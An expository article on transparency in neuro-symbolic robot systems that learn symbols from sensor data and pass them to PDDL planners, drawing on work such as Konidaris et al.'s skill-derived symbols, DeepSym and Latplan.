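# Transparency and explanation in systems that hand learned abstractions to a symbolic reasoner

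## What it means to hand learned abstractions to a symbolic reasoner

A bottom-up hybrid system is a robot or software agent that learns from raw sensor data, compresses what it has learned into discrete symbols, and passes those symbols to a separate program that decides what to do. That program is usually a symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. Roboticists call such systems "neuro-symbolic" because a neural network typically does the learning and a program from the older, logic-based tradition of artificial intelligence does the reasoning.

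Symbolic methods and deep networks each have a weakness that the other might repair. *Merging symbolic and data-driven AI for robot autonomy* (Meli, Sridharan and colleagues, 2025) points out that symbolic methods tend to need extensive prior knowledge of the robot and its surroundings, while deep networks used directly on robots hinder transparency and can respond arbitrarily in novel situations. If a robot could learn its own facts and rules, and a planner could use them, the system might be both flexible and legible to people. Whether it would be is less clear, and a small example shows the difficulties.

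### A door that may be locked

Suppose a robot must open a door that may be locked, and a key hangs on a hook nearby. At any moment the robot's raw input is a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, or 921,600 numbers, plus a few dozen readings from its joints and a force sensor in its wrist. No single one of these numbers corresponds to the lock.

A planner needs a much coarser description. It works with predicates, which are symbols with slots for objects. A symbol is a name for a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether a state belongs to the set, so a predicate with its slots filled is true or false in a given state. The two predicates that matter most here are `(locked ?d)`, which is true when door `?d` is locked, and `(holding ?k)`, which is true when the robot has key `?k` in its gripper. The question marks show the slots. The goal uses another predicate, `(open ?d)`.

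The symbol `(locked d1)` needs a grounding, which is a link to the sensor readings that make it true. In a learned system, the grounding is typically a trained classifier. A locked door and an unlocked one look alike, so a camera image alone would probably not be enough. The robot might press the handle, push, and feed the resistance and the hinge's movement to the classifier, which returns true or false.

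The robot also has skills, meaning low-level behaviours such as turning a key, which it can start and which end by themselves. For each skill the planner has an operator: a rule that gives what must hold before the skill can run and what changes afterwards. The usual language for writing operators is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined for a planning competition. They meant it to express only the "physics" of a domain, that is, which predicates exist, which actions are possible and what the actions do, with no advice on how to solve problems. *PDDL-ART* (2026), a recent system for robot manipulation, still treats it as the standard formalism. Three operators cover the door:

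```
(:action fetch-key
  :parameters (?k - key)
  :precondition (not (holding ?k))
  :effect (holding ?k))

(:action unlock
  :parameters (?d - door ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (locked ?d) (holding ?k))
  :effect (not (locked ?d)))

(:action open-door
  :parameters (?d - door)
  :precondition (and (not (locked ?d)) (not (open ?d)))
  :effect (open ?d))
```

The `unlock` rule doesn't require the key to fit the lock. This is harmless with one key and one door, but it would cause errors in an office building with many of both. Anyone who reads the rule can see that the requirement is missing.

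The planner represents a state *s* as the set of facts that are true in it, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An operator *A* can run when *s* meets its preconditions. As Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, sets out, the operator then produces the new state (*s* \ Del(*A*)) ∪ Add(*A*): remove the facts the operator makes false, add the ones it makes true, leave everything else alone. Start with the set {locked(d1)} and the goal open(d1). The `open-door` operator cannot run, because the door is locked, and `unlock` cannot run without the key. That leaves `fetch-key`, which yields {locked(d1), holding(k1)}. Now `unlock` can run, then `open-door`, and the planner prints:

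```
(fetch-key k1)
(unlock d1 k1)
(open-door d1)
```

If the classifier had labeled the door unlocked, the same three operators would have produced a one-step plan, `(open-door d1)`. Nobody wrote either plan in advance. Current systems run this loop with learned components. In *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026), classifiers turn the continuous state into a set of true predicates, a planner searches over the operators, and each chosen operator starts a low-level skill. When the skill ends, the system re-evaluates the predicates to check whether it must replan.

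A person watching might ask, "Why did you fetch the key first?" *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) uses almost this case, and its basic form of answer is that action A is in the plan to allow action B. A well-known method, described in the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), follows a chain of causal links from the action to the goal. For the door, a short program could step through the plan and print: "Unlocking d1 requires holding k1. Opening d1 requires that it be unlocked. Opening d1 is the goal."

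That answer is obvious in a three-step plan but much less so in a long one. Fox and colleagues give the example of a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network will no longer have the slack to reconfigure by the evening peak. They also note that "why did you do that?" often means "I would have done something else". A person who would have tried the handle wants to know why that would fail, and here the explanation can be read directly from the operator, since `open-door` requires an unlocked door.

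### Where the symbols come from

Nothing in the example so far depends on learning. An engineer could have written every predicate and operator by hand, as engineers did for decades. The robot Shakey, for example, used a planner called STRIPS, which the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971. Shakey's actions included pushing objects and using them to block and unblock doors (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024, *Introduction to AI Planning*). *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics* (Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues) argues that hand-designed symbols, however good, become fragile after even minor changes to the robot's body, environment or task that the designers did not foresee.

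One remedy is to keep the human names and learn only the groundings. An engineer writes `locked`, collects examples of locked and unlocked doors, and trains the classifier. Ugur and colleagues separate this approach from a more ambitious one in which the network also discovers the symbols. The term "bottom-up" properly belongs to the more ambitious approach. *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (2026) uses it for a method that forms symbols by grouping similar effects of a robot's own actions on objects. Such a robot might push several hundred doors, sort them into doors that swing and doors that stay put, and learn to predict which will happen. The stay-put category serves roughly the same purpose as `locked`, but it also includes doors that are jammed or blocked by a chair, and its label is something like `symbol_17`. A planner can use that label just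 as well, but a person who reads `(not (symbol_17 d1))` learns nothing from it until somebody works out what the category covers.

Systems at the far end have no symbols for a planner to use. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a network in simulation to turn camera images and joint readings into target joint angles, which an existing whole-body controller then carries out on a humanoid robot. Vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction, belong to the same end-to-end family. On real doors, the trained network succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators steering the same robot through a headset and 60% for novices. An inability of learned controllers to open doors is therefore no longer a valid argument for symbols.

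The doors in those tests had levers or push bars, and locked doors were not among the categories. More importantly, there is no place in the trained network to look up whether it has detected a lock. The developers divided the task into approaching, opening and walking through, and used the positions of the handle and hinge to tell these stages apart when they rewarded the network in training. This division shaped the network's behaviour, but the network does not output the current stage when it runs. Quartey observes that such controllers in general may use task-level information internally without exposing it in a form that another component can interpret.

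### Reading, checking and tracing

The word "transparent" can mean several things. Fox and colleagues call planners transparent because programmers, at least, understand how a planner reaches its decisions. A user may instead want to read what the system currently treats as true, check whether it is true, or trace why the system chose an action. A system can offer any one of these without the others.

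Reading the symbolic model is the easiest to picture. The state is a short list and the operators fit on half a page, so a newcomer can follow them if the names are clear.

Checking is harder, because a readable statement can be false. Suppose damp has swollen the door in its frame. The robot pushes, the door stays put, and the classifier returns `(locked d1)`. The robot fetches the key and turns it, which locks a door that was merely stuck. If asked why it fetched the key, the system gives the same answer as before, which correctly describes how the planner reached its decision even though the door was not locked. Quartey points out that the planner receives only an estimate of the physical state, and that a plan is correct relative to its specification, its grounding and its action model. Errors also add up. If a plan rests on ten facts and each classifier is right 98% of the time, independently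 of the others, all ten are right in only about 82% of cases.

Counting missing facts as false is convenient for search, but it makes the problem worse because when a classifier fails to detect a lock, the planner treats the door as unlocked. Quartey warns against this confusion, giving the example that failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is none.

Operators need checking as much as facts do, and people who read them can still miss mistakes. In a planning example from their lecture notes, Aiello and Georgievski describe an agent that starts inside a locked house without the keys and must end up outside with them. The printed plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and exit. But the `exit` operator requires only that the agent be inside, so getting the keys and walking out through the locked door is also a valid plan, and a shorter one. The mistake is harmless in lecture notes,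 and explicit rules have the real advantage of letting a reader find it. But it occurred in a model with only three predicates, and a robot that has learned several dozen operators, some of them over symbols nobody named, has far more places for such errors.

The same slip also affects tracing. The method of causal links cannot explain why the agent unlocked the door, because no later step and no part of the goal depends on the door being unlocked. Where the links do exist, tracing is the strongest form of explanation a planner offers. Deleting `(locked d1)` from the state shortens the plan from three steps to one, which shows that the plan depended on that fact. An engineer could also train a small classifier to detect "locked" from inside an end-to-end network, but even high accuracy would not by itself establish that the network's movements depended on what the classifier detected.

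### Symbols for the machine and symbols for people

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that symbols no person could understand would be a problem even if a robot reasoned flawlessly with them. They write that people call for neuro-symbolic systems for two independent reasons, because a machine may need symbols for its own reasoning and because people need symbols to talk to the machine. They leave open whether general intelligence requires internal symbols, but hold that people need symbols to communicate with machines either way.

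Kambhampati and colleagues argue, by ruling out the alternatives, that the system needs an interface made of symbols its users already understand. Without shared symbols, people would have to either learn the machine's internal representations or exchange raw data with it, such as images, video and motion paths. They call the first option a poor way for us to design our own future. Raw data works well enough for showing a robot how to grip a handle but badly for an instruction like "leave this door shut after six unless the alarm is off", and they think the mental load of communicating only in that way would be intolerable. They do not claim that the interface must be *only* symbolic, which makes their position easier to defend.

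This conclusion is awkward for bottom-up systems, because Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that abstractions a learning system creates for itself will match human ones. They warn that symbols learned from the system's own perspective may make no sense to people. The planner may work well with `symbol_17` even if the symbol is useless to the householder. Kambhampati and colleagues add that any learned grounding will be "noisy at best", even when people supply the vocabulary.

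The argument also suggests that, if people need symbols only at the interface, engineers can add the interface afterwards and leave the inside of the system unchanged. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a project of their own that does this. Users supply positive and negative examples of each concept, and the system trains a classifier for each. It then samples the behaviour of an opaque decision-maker to estimate preconditions and costs in the users' terms. When it can find no explanation in the available vocabulary, it can detect that a concept may be missing. The resulting explanations approximate how the decision came about. A hybrid system whose planner actually uses the symbols can show the derivation itself, which seems the better reason to build one, provided people can understand the symbols.

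Language models have since made the distinction more pressing, because they write out intermediate steps in ordinary words and so appear to meet both needs at once. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether they do by training four small models on different kinds of written reasoning and asking 100 people to rate how well they could follow each kind. Raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but people rated those traces the least interpretable. Traces that an algorithm had generated to be correct got the best ratings and helped the models least. The experiment is weak evidence on its own, because it used one question-answering dataset and measured opinions, not whether readers could catch an error. Its results do fit the 2021 argument,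 and suggest that what helps a machine can differ from what helps a reader even when both are in English. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) goes further and recommends basing trust on verification of the solution, regardless of how the intermediate text looks.

What people gain from handing learned abstractions to a symbolic reasoner depends on whether they can read the symbols and check that they are true, whether the abstractions carry over to new situations, and how much information is lost in making them readable. For example, a `locked` predicate learned on lever handles may or may not work on a sliding door with a card reader. The predicate also reduces everything the robot felt when it pushed the door to one bit. The planner doesn't receive the stiffness of the hinge, the give in the frame or the faint movement that separates a stuck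 door from a bolted one, which a network working from the raw readings could have used.

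## A robot that derives its symbols from its own skills

Some of the detail that a symbol leaves out is irrelevant to the plan. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out exactly which distinctions a planner needs if it only has to evaluate plans made from a given set of skills. They then had a robot learn those distinctions from its own sensor data.

In the usual practice, which they call "symbol-down", engineers first decide how to describe the world, then write perception and control programs to fit that description. An engineer can test a motor skill by running it, but has no comparable test for whether `locked` was the right predicate. Their "skill-up" approach instead takes the skills as given and derives the symbols from them.

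### When a two-step plan works

In the notation of Konidaris and colleagues, a symbol σ_Z has a grounding set Z = {s ∈ S | τ_Z(s) = True}, where S contains every low-level state the robot could be in and τ_Z is the symbol's test, or grounding classifier. For their example `AtTable13`, Z contains every state that counts as being at one particular table. Applying "and" to symbols corresponds to taking the intersection of their grounding sets, "or" to the union, and "not" to the complement. A planner can work with the symbols' names alone, as long as its results match what the sets would have given.

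Each skill has a start set, the states from which it can run. The robot can tell whether a skill can run from its current state, but it does not know the full start set in advance.

Suppose the robot is somewhere in a set of states Z and the plan is to run skill o₁ and then skill o₂. The first step is safe only if all of Z lies inside the start set I₁. Let Z₁ be the set of every state in which o₁ might leave the robot. The second step is safe only if all of Z₁ lies inside I₂. So the plan is certain to run exactly when

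Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂.

Z₁ must lie entirely inside I₂, because otherwise the robot might end up in the part of Z₁ outside I₂, where it can't run the second skill. In a longer plan, the same check applies to each pair of consecutive skills. The goal counts as one more skill, which can run only in states that satisfy the goal.

A symbol for each skill's start set (its precondition) and a way to compute the set of states the skill leads to (its effect) are therefore enough to judge any plan. Both are also necessary, because the condition is an "if and only if". Any other method that always gave the right answer would have to draw the same distinctions.

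The paper's opening example is a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. It has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key when close to it, and using the key when next to the lock with the key in hand. Four true-or-false variables are enough to plan with:

| After this step | Near key | Next to lock | Holding key | Lock open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | no | no |
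| Approach key | yes | no | no | no |
| Pick up key | yes | no | yes | no |
| Approach lock | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Use key | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Picking up the key requires a "yes" in the first column, and using it requires a "yes" in both the second and the third. If the plan leaves out the pick-up, every state the robot could be in when it reaches the lock is outside the last skill's start set. If the plan includes the pick-up but the gripper sometimes drops the key, some of the possible states are inside the start set and others are outside, so the strict test rejects that plan too.

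The same table works for a small grid world, a large one and a physical robot with cameras and joints. Better sensors make the skills harder to build, but once the skills exist, the planning problem stays the same size. The key's colour has no symbol because no skill depends on it.

Z₁ can be hard to compute, because a skill that led from every starting state to a different, arbitrary end state could only be described completely by an endless list. Konidaris and colleagues therefore rely on skills that end in much the same states wherever they begin, or that reset some variables and leave the others unchanged. "Walk through the door you are facing" does neither, since the result depends on the door, but the robot can split it into one skill per door. Given such skills, their algorithm writes a complete PDDL description using only each skill's start set, end set and list of changed variables.

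### From sets to probabilities

The researchers tested the method in a simulated playroom, where 33 numbers describe the state and the agent operates buttons, a bell and a light switch. When they wrote the start and end sets by hand, an ordinary planner solved a 13-step problem in under 3 milliseconds. But the exact sets that the agent learned from thousands of examples were too brittle for planning.

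The reason is a difference of about 0.004 units. The hand must be within 0.05 units of a button to press it, and the skill that moves the hand there stops within 0.05 units. One learned start set put an edge at about 0.046. Under the strict test, that difference is enough to rule out pressing a button after moving the hand to it.

So they replaced yes-or-no membership with probabilities. An effect symbol now names a distribution over the states in which a skill may leave the robot, and a precondition symbol names a classifier that returns the probability that a skill can run from a given state. The probability that a whole plan of *n* skills can run is

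∏ⱼ ∫ P(s ∈ Iⱼ) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds, for j = 1 to *n*,

where Zⱼ₋₁ is the distribution of states just before step *j*. Each integral averages the chance of being able to run the next skill over the states the robot might be in, and the product combines the steps. Say that picking up the key leaves it in the gripper nine times in ten, that the robot then stops close enough to the lock 95% of the time, and that nothing else goes wrong. The plan scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, where the strict test would have returned a flat no.

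The probabilistic version worked on a small video game with ladders, doors, a key and treasure. After 4,000 randomly chosen skill executions, the agent had a model that a planner could use to find, in under a fifth of a second, a way to fetch the treasure and return. That task takes at least 42 skill executions. The model had 345 rules. Many of them covered positions the player can never occupy, such as the inside of a concrete block, because nothing in the agent's experience had contradicted them. These rules did not harm planning, but anyone auditing the model would have had to read them.

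### The cupboard robot

The physical robot, Anathema Device, had a wheeled base, two arms and a depth camera. It had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. A switch controlled a light inside the cupboard, and when the light was on, it was too bright for the robot to perceive objects there. The open cupboard door blocked access to the switch, and the robot could not open or close the cupboard or the cooler while holding the bottle.

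Konidaris and colleagues programmed ten skills: driving to each container, opening and closing each, turning the switch on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle. The skills located handles using printed markers stuck beside them, but the symbol-learning process did not use the markers. Nobody wrote the constraints between the skills into a model for the planner, so the robot had to infer them from 167 skill executions. The researchers picked these executions by hand to cover the possibilities evenly.

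The robot made a depth recording of the scene before and after each skill execution, and the software converted the recording into a three-dimensional grid of occupied and empty cells. It then described each state with 30 numbers: 15 from the compressed grids, three for the robot's position and heading, and 12 for its joint angles. The system produced 12 operators from this data, two more than the number of skills, because picking up and putting down each have different conditions at the cupboard and at the cooler.

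The planner found its two test plans in 5 and 4 milliseconds. Perception was far slower, with alignment of the depth images sometimes taking as long as 45 seconds. In the first test, the robot started at the cooler, which held the bottle, and had to end with the bottle in the cupboard and the light off. It opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. Then it drove to the cupboard, switched off the light, opened the cupboard door and only then went back for the bottle.

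That looks odd to a bystander, but the operators account for it. Putting the bottle in the cupboard requires the door to be open and the switch to be off, turning the switch requires the door to be closed, and opening the door requires empty hands. A program could follow those links to answer "why didn't you take the bottle straight away?" It could not explain why the light matters, because the operator includes the condition that the switch be off but nothing about glare.

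### What a person could read

The learned operators refer to symbols by number. To find out what the numbers stood for, the researchers drew 200 samples from each symbol's distribution and averaged the resulting images. `symbol5` came out as a somewhat blurred cupboard with its door open. Some of their readings:

| Symbol | What the picture shows, in the researchers' words or close to them |
|---|---|
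| `symbol1` | robot in front of the cupboard |
| `symbol3` | arms stowed, so not carrying anything |
| `symbol4` | cupboard closed |
| `symbol5` | cupboard open |
| `symbol6` | switch up (light off) |
| `symbol7` | switch down (light on) |
| `symbol11` | no object in the cooler |

With this key, it is easy to follow the operator for opening the cupboard, which requires `symbol1`, `symbol3` and `symbol4` and replaces `symbol4` with `symbol5`. But people wrote the key's right-hand column, because the robot supplied only a number, a distribution and the data for a picture, not a name. Even the goals for the two test plans are written as numbered symbols, with English explanations in comments that a planner ignores.

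The pictures also need to be read with care, because a symbol constrains only some of the 30 numbers and the researchers had to fill in the rest from other data to draw them. For example, the picture of `symbol5` includes the inside of the cupboard, although the symbol applies whether or not a bottle stands there.

More surprisingly, the robot has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". In its training data the bottle was always in the cooler, the gripper or the cupboard, so the operator for taking it out of the cupboard requires only that the cooler and the gripper are empty. That is correct for this room, but if a visitor took the bottle away, the same conditions would hold and the planner would send the robot to collect it from an empty cupboard. A reader can spot this assumption in the rules, but only if someone has already worked out what `symbol11` means.

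Readers could also find errors, but it is harder to tell them from facts. The operator for opening the cooler has a failure chance of about 8% because, in one of 13 real attempts, the robot pushed too hard and the lid bounced shut. The operator for driving to the cupboard has a 4% chance of flipping the light switch, which Konidaris and colleagues trace to a compression error in a single recorded transition. The operator for closing the cupboard has a 24% chance of turning the light on, which they do not discuss and which is probably another mistake of the same kind. All three appear in the model in the same form. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions can combine randomness in the world, uncertainty from learning and uncertainty from abstraction. A reader cannot tell from a single percentage how much each contributes.

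### How far the guarantee goes

The theorem establishes what a planner must be able to represent, but a particular robot may not have learned it correctly, as the false light-switch effect shows. In *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019) combined the procedure with a system that acquires its own skills. They also had difficulties in the abstraction step, which they reduced by studying which types of classifier are suitable for grounding the symbols.

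The symbols are also correct only relative to the skills. Konidaris and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of skills for the same robot in the same room. The robot needs symbols such as `AtLeftWall` if its skills drive it to the middle of each wall, but symbols such as `LowerLeftCorner` if its skills make it follow a wall until the next corner or door.

This probably explains why the cupboard symbols were so easy to name. People had designed skills called "open cupboard" and "switch off", and those skills depend on distinctions people already make. This is therefore only a weak test of Kambhampati and colleagues' worry that a machine's own abstractions may make no sense to its users. A robot that had found its skills by trial and error might well need a symbol for a set of states that no one has a word for.

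Some skills do not fit the framework. When a robot uses a motion planner to grasp something, whether the grasp is possible depends on the exact geometry of the scene, and where the hand ends up may depend on the height of the shelf. Konidaris and colleagues call this problem "fundamental and intractable" and expect some compromise. Their method also assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant. The closed cupboard violated that assumption, so the software filled in hidden regions with what the camera had last seen there and assumed that a container stayed unchanged after the robot left it. In the worst case, the PDDL description can grow exponentially with the number of skills. The physical evidence is two plans in one room, which the researchers call a "very limited demonstration".

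### Moving the symbols to new rooms and objects

The 2018 symbol for "in front of the cupboard" is a distribution over map coordinates, so the robot has to relearn it if somebody moves the cupboard. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris (2020) addressed this problem by defining symbols over what the agent senses around itself. An agent that learns the symbol "there is a ladder below me" can use it on any level of a game.

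Such symbols are portable because they leave out location, but without location they are not enough to plan with. In one example, a robot moves around a building whose dead ends all look alike. Going inward from a dead end leads to one of two kinds of junction, and the outcome seems random but depends on which dead end the robot started from. Attaching a number to each symbol, as in `dead-end(3)`, solves this, provided the robot learns for each new task how its skills lead from one number to another. James and colleagues proved that the portable symbols and these task-specific numbers are together enough to judge any plan. Learning the numbers takes much less data than starting over. On levels of the treasure game, the agent at first needed about 1,600 samples per level, then about 900 after four levels and 700 after seven.

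James, Rosman and Konidaris next attached symbols to objects. In *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning* (2022), the agent groups objects into types according to what its skills do to them. Two doors that both respond to the "open" skill become one type, and a single predicate with a slot for the object replaces a separate symbol for each door. With three stackable blocks, this cut the model from 30 operators to 6. The method assumes that something else has already separated the scene into objects.

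Grouping objects by their observed effects can produce wrong types when the agent has little experience. In a crafting game, the agent created a separate type for some materials, which it treated as objects it could pick up but not craft with, only because it had never seen them used in the 20 episodes it learned from. Types can also leave out differences that matter. If only one particular key opens a door, the agent needs to know which key it has, and the hand-written `unlock` operator for the office building does not distinguish between keys. James and colleagues handle such cases by adding object identities and locations to operators, but the agent must relearn these for each task.

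They tested the approach on Minecraft levels, using images of the objects as input. The first task needed a plan of at least 28 skills. Across five further levels with different layouts, the agent had to learn fewer new operators as it went on. A person reading the result still sees names like `symbol_37` and `type0`. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022), a short overview of this line of work, also describes running the procedure on its own output to get symbols defined over other symbols. Plans became shorter at each level of abstraction, but the effects of each step became less certain.

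Recent systems relax the assumption that a robot starts with well-understood skills. *SkillWrapper* (2025) treats skills as black boxes. The robot can observe whether an attempt succeeded but has no information about where a skill can start or stop. The paper also sets out its own soundness and completeness conditions. *Symskill* (2025) learns skills and symbols together, using predicates that relate two objects' positions and orientations. Its operators also list what must stay true while a skill runs.

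In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), each learned skill predicts both its next movements and how the predicates will change. The system uses the predicted changes to check whether the skill had its intended effect and to replan if necessary. However, it assumes that the PDDL operators already exist. When engineers write those operators, they can give the predicates readable names from the start, but they must again decide which distinctions the robot needs.

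## Symbols that a neural network discovers without names

In *DeepSym*, Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to find the distinctions a robot needs. A simulated robot arm poked and stacked objects, the network sorted the objects by what happened to them, and a decision tree turned the result into rules for a planner. Konidaris and colleagues also derived symbols from what a robot can do, but their earlier method formed separate symbols for each skill. DeepSym uses one network for all the pokes, and its symbols describe individual objects rather than a whole room.

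### From a ball to two bits

The arm can poke an object from the front, side, or top, or release one object above another. The objects are balls, cubes, cups, and cylinders that stand upright or lie on their sides, and each type comes in ten sizes. For every poke, the robot records the action, a depth image of the object, and the effect. The effect consists of four numbers: the object's movement in two horizontal directions, the change in its height, and the change in force at the robot's wrist.

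Take one ball. Its image is a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, each of which holds a distance from the camera. The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces this patch to two bits. The second half, the decoder, receives only those two bits and the choice of action, and must predict the four numbers. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

L = ½ Σᵢ (g(f(oᵢ), aᵢ) − eᵢ)²,

where f is the encoder, g is the decoder, and oᵢ, aᵢ and eᵢ are the image, action and effect in interaction *i*. Nothing in the formula refers to balls or cubes. But a ball rolls away when the arm pokes it and a cube does not, so a network that gave both the same bits would predict badly for at least one of them.

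The researchers did not fix the number of bits in advance. They started with one and added more until the prediction error stopped falling significantly, which happened at two. These are the averages over ten training runs:

| Object | Usual code | Share of objects with that code | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 00 | 99.9% | rollable in all directions |
| Cube | 01 | 99.9% | pushable |
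| Upright cylinder | 01 | 99.9% | pushable |
| Lying cylinder | 10 | 93.0% | rollable in a single direction |
| Cup | 11 | 100% | pushable and insertable |

The bits are arbitrary. Another training run may give balls the code 10, so the researchers renumbered the codes in each run before averaging across runs.

Cubes and upright cylinders look different in camera images but share a code because they respond alike to every poke. The codes also leave out size, which hardly affects what a poke does. Size matters when the robot stacks things, since a ball drops into a large cup but rests on the rim of a small one. For stacking, the researchers trained a second network that takes both objects' existing codes and adds one bit for the pair. When the lower object is a cup, that bit roughly tracks whether the upper object will fit inside.

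### From two bits to a tower

A symbolic planner cannot use a neural decoder directly, so the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the decoder's effect category from five bits, two for each object and one for the pair. The tree tests one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the frequencies of the possible effects. It has 24 leaves and classifies 94.8% of cases correctly. Each path through the tree becomes one operator in PPDDL, a version of PDDL with probabilistic effects. The bits along the path become the operator's preconditions, and the frequencies at the leaf become the probabilities of its effects.

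For a ball above a cup that is too small for it, the operator looks like this in simplified form, with the codes numbered as in the table:

```
(:action stack-path
  :parameters (?above ?below)
  :precondition (and (not (bit1 ?above)) (not (bit2 ?above))
                     (bit1 ?below) (bit2 ?below)
                     (not (pair-bit ?above ?below)))
  :effect (probabilistic 0.959 (effect2)))
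```

Here `effect2` means that the ball comes to rest on top of the cup. If the pair bit is true instead, the ball drops into the cup with probability 0.894. A planner can use the first rule to build a tall tower, but it needs a larger cup and the second rule to keep the tower low.

The researchers, not the network, wrote the predicates for a tower's height and the number of objects in it, along with the threshold that separates stacking from inserting. A user who asks for "a tower of height three from four objects" is therefore using terms that people defined on top of the discovered codes.

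On 20 random problems, the planner found a feasible plan in 95% of cases and the robot carried it out successfully in 70%. For comparison, Ahmetoglu and colleagues trained a network with an ordinary continuous middle layer and sorted its values into four clusters afterwards. That version managed 25% and 15%, mainly because it misclassified cups. They then gave DeepSym four objects and asked for towers of different heights, with 25 runs each:

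| Height | Estimated chance that the plan works | Wrong plan | Right plan, failed execution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| 3 | 93% | 20% | 24% | 56% |
| 2 | 86% | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 36% | 32% |

Low towers are harder because the robot has to drop objects into one another. A cautious user would most want to rely on the model's estimated probabilities, but their accuracy is uneven. For height two, 3 of the 20 correct plans failed, about as often as the model predicted. But for height three, 6 of 20 failed, against a predicted 7%, and for height one, 9 of 17 failed, against a predicted 32%. Most of the wrong plans came from a misread pair bit, a grounding error that nobody could find by reading the rules.

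### What training leaves out of a symbol

Ugur and colleagues classify these methods by whether the network learns to reconstruct its input, predict effects, or support planning. This choice determines which differences in the world can affect the symbols, so it matters to anyone trying to interpret them.

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, a system that receives pairs of unlabeled images showing a puzzle before and after a move. An encoder compresses each image into a string of bits, and a decoder must reconstruct the image from them. Given a starting image and a goal image, a planner searches for a route between their bit strings, and the decoder draws each step. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) extended the system to write a complete PDDL file. Using one such file, an ordinary planner found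 an optimal 14-step solution to a sliding puzzle with 15 tiles.

The file contains 200 propositions, `z0` to `z199`, and actions with names like `a398`. A person can follow the solution as a series of pictures, a form of transparency that DeepSym's rules lack. But nobody can learn why a move is legal from preconditions such as `(not (z16))`. The system also needs retraining whenever somebody adds a new object.

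Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a symbol keeps the same value. Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, found that some of Latplan's bits flipped at random between nearly identical images. The decoder had learned to ignore those bits, so the reconstructed images still looked perfect, but the planner treated one arrangement of tiles as several different states. Sometimes it found no route because the flips had cut the goal off from the start. Asai and Kajino also found that a sign error in the original program's training formula had been suppressing much of the randomness.

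One remedy for unstable bits is to penalize every true bit, which makes unused bits settle at false. In tests on noisy images with three network sizes, this raised the number of problems solved out of 100 from 14, 6 and 6 to 43, 48 and 33, though more than half remained unsolved at each size. The planner was given every legal move so that only the quality of the symbols would affect the results. Unstable bits are also hard for people to interpret, since no name can be right for a bit whose value changes while the scene stays the same.

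Ahmetoglu and colleagues compared reconstruction with effect prediction. When they trained a two-bit network to reconstruct their depth images, the same code was the most common one for every object type. Two bits are far too few to reconstruct an image, so this was a hard test for reconstruction. Still, it shows that a small code captures little about rolling or stacking unless training rewards that information.

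Effect prediction can discard too much information, as happened when DeepSym was applied to a puzzle of eight sliding digits. A single move changes only the gap and one neighbouring tile, so DeepSym's 13 bits recorded where the gap was and sometimes a digit next to it. Given a picture of the solved board as a goal, the planner moved the gap to the right square without accounting for the other tiles. For goals up to four moves away, the gap ended up in the right place 88% to 93% of the time. Those plans reached the goal as the symbols represented it, but the board visibly did not match the picture.

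A third option is to keep whichever symbols make planning work best. Tom Silver and colleagues, for example, generate candidate predicates from a grammar and score them by a planner's performance on training tasks. Pan, Liu and Mao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, object that many different sets of symbols can score almost equally well, so the score is not a good reason to prefer one. Two robots with the same success rate might sort the same situations into quite different categories.

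### Symbols that make a problem easier to solve

Pan and colleagues propose a different criterion. A symbol is useful if fixing its value makes the rest of the problem easy without ruling out the best solution. Their example is a person who wants to take a bag to the office. At first the movements of the person and the bag have to be planned together, but once "the bag is being carried" is settled, the bag's path needs no separate thought. In general,

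min over x of h(x) = min over ψ of [ min over x with symbol value ψ of h(x) ],

where x contains all the decisions, h is the cost and ψ is a choice of values for the symbols. The equation holds for any way of dividing up the decisions. The difficulty is to find a division with few parts, each of them easy to solve.

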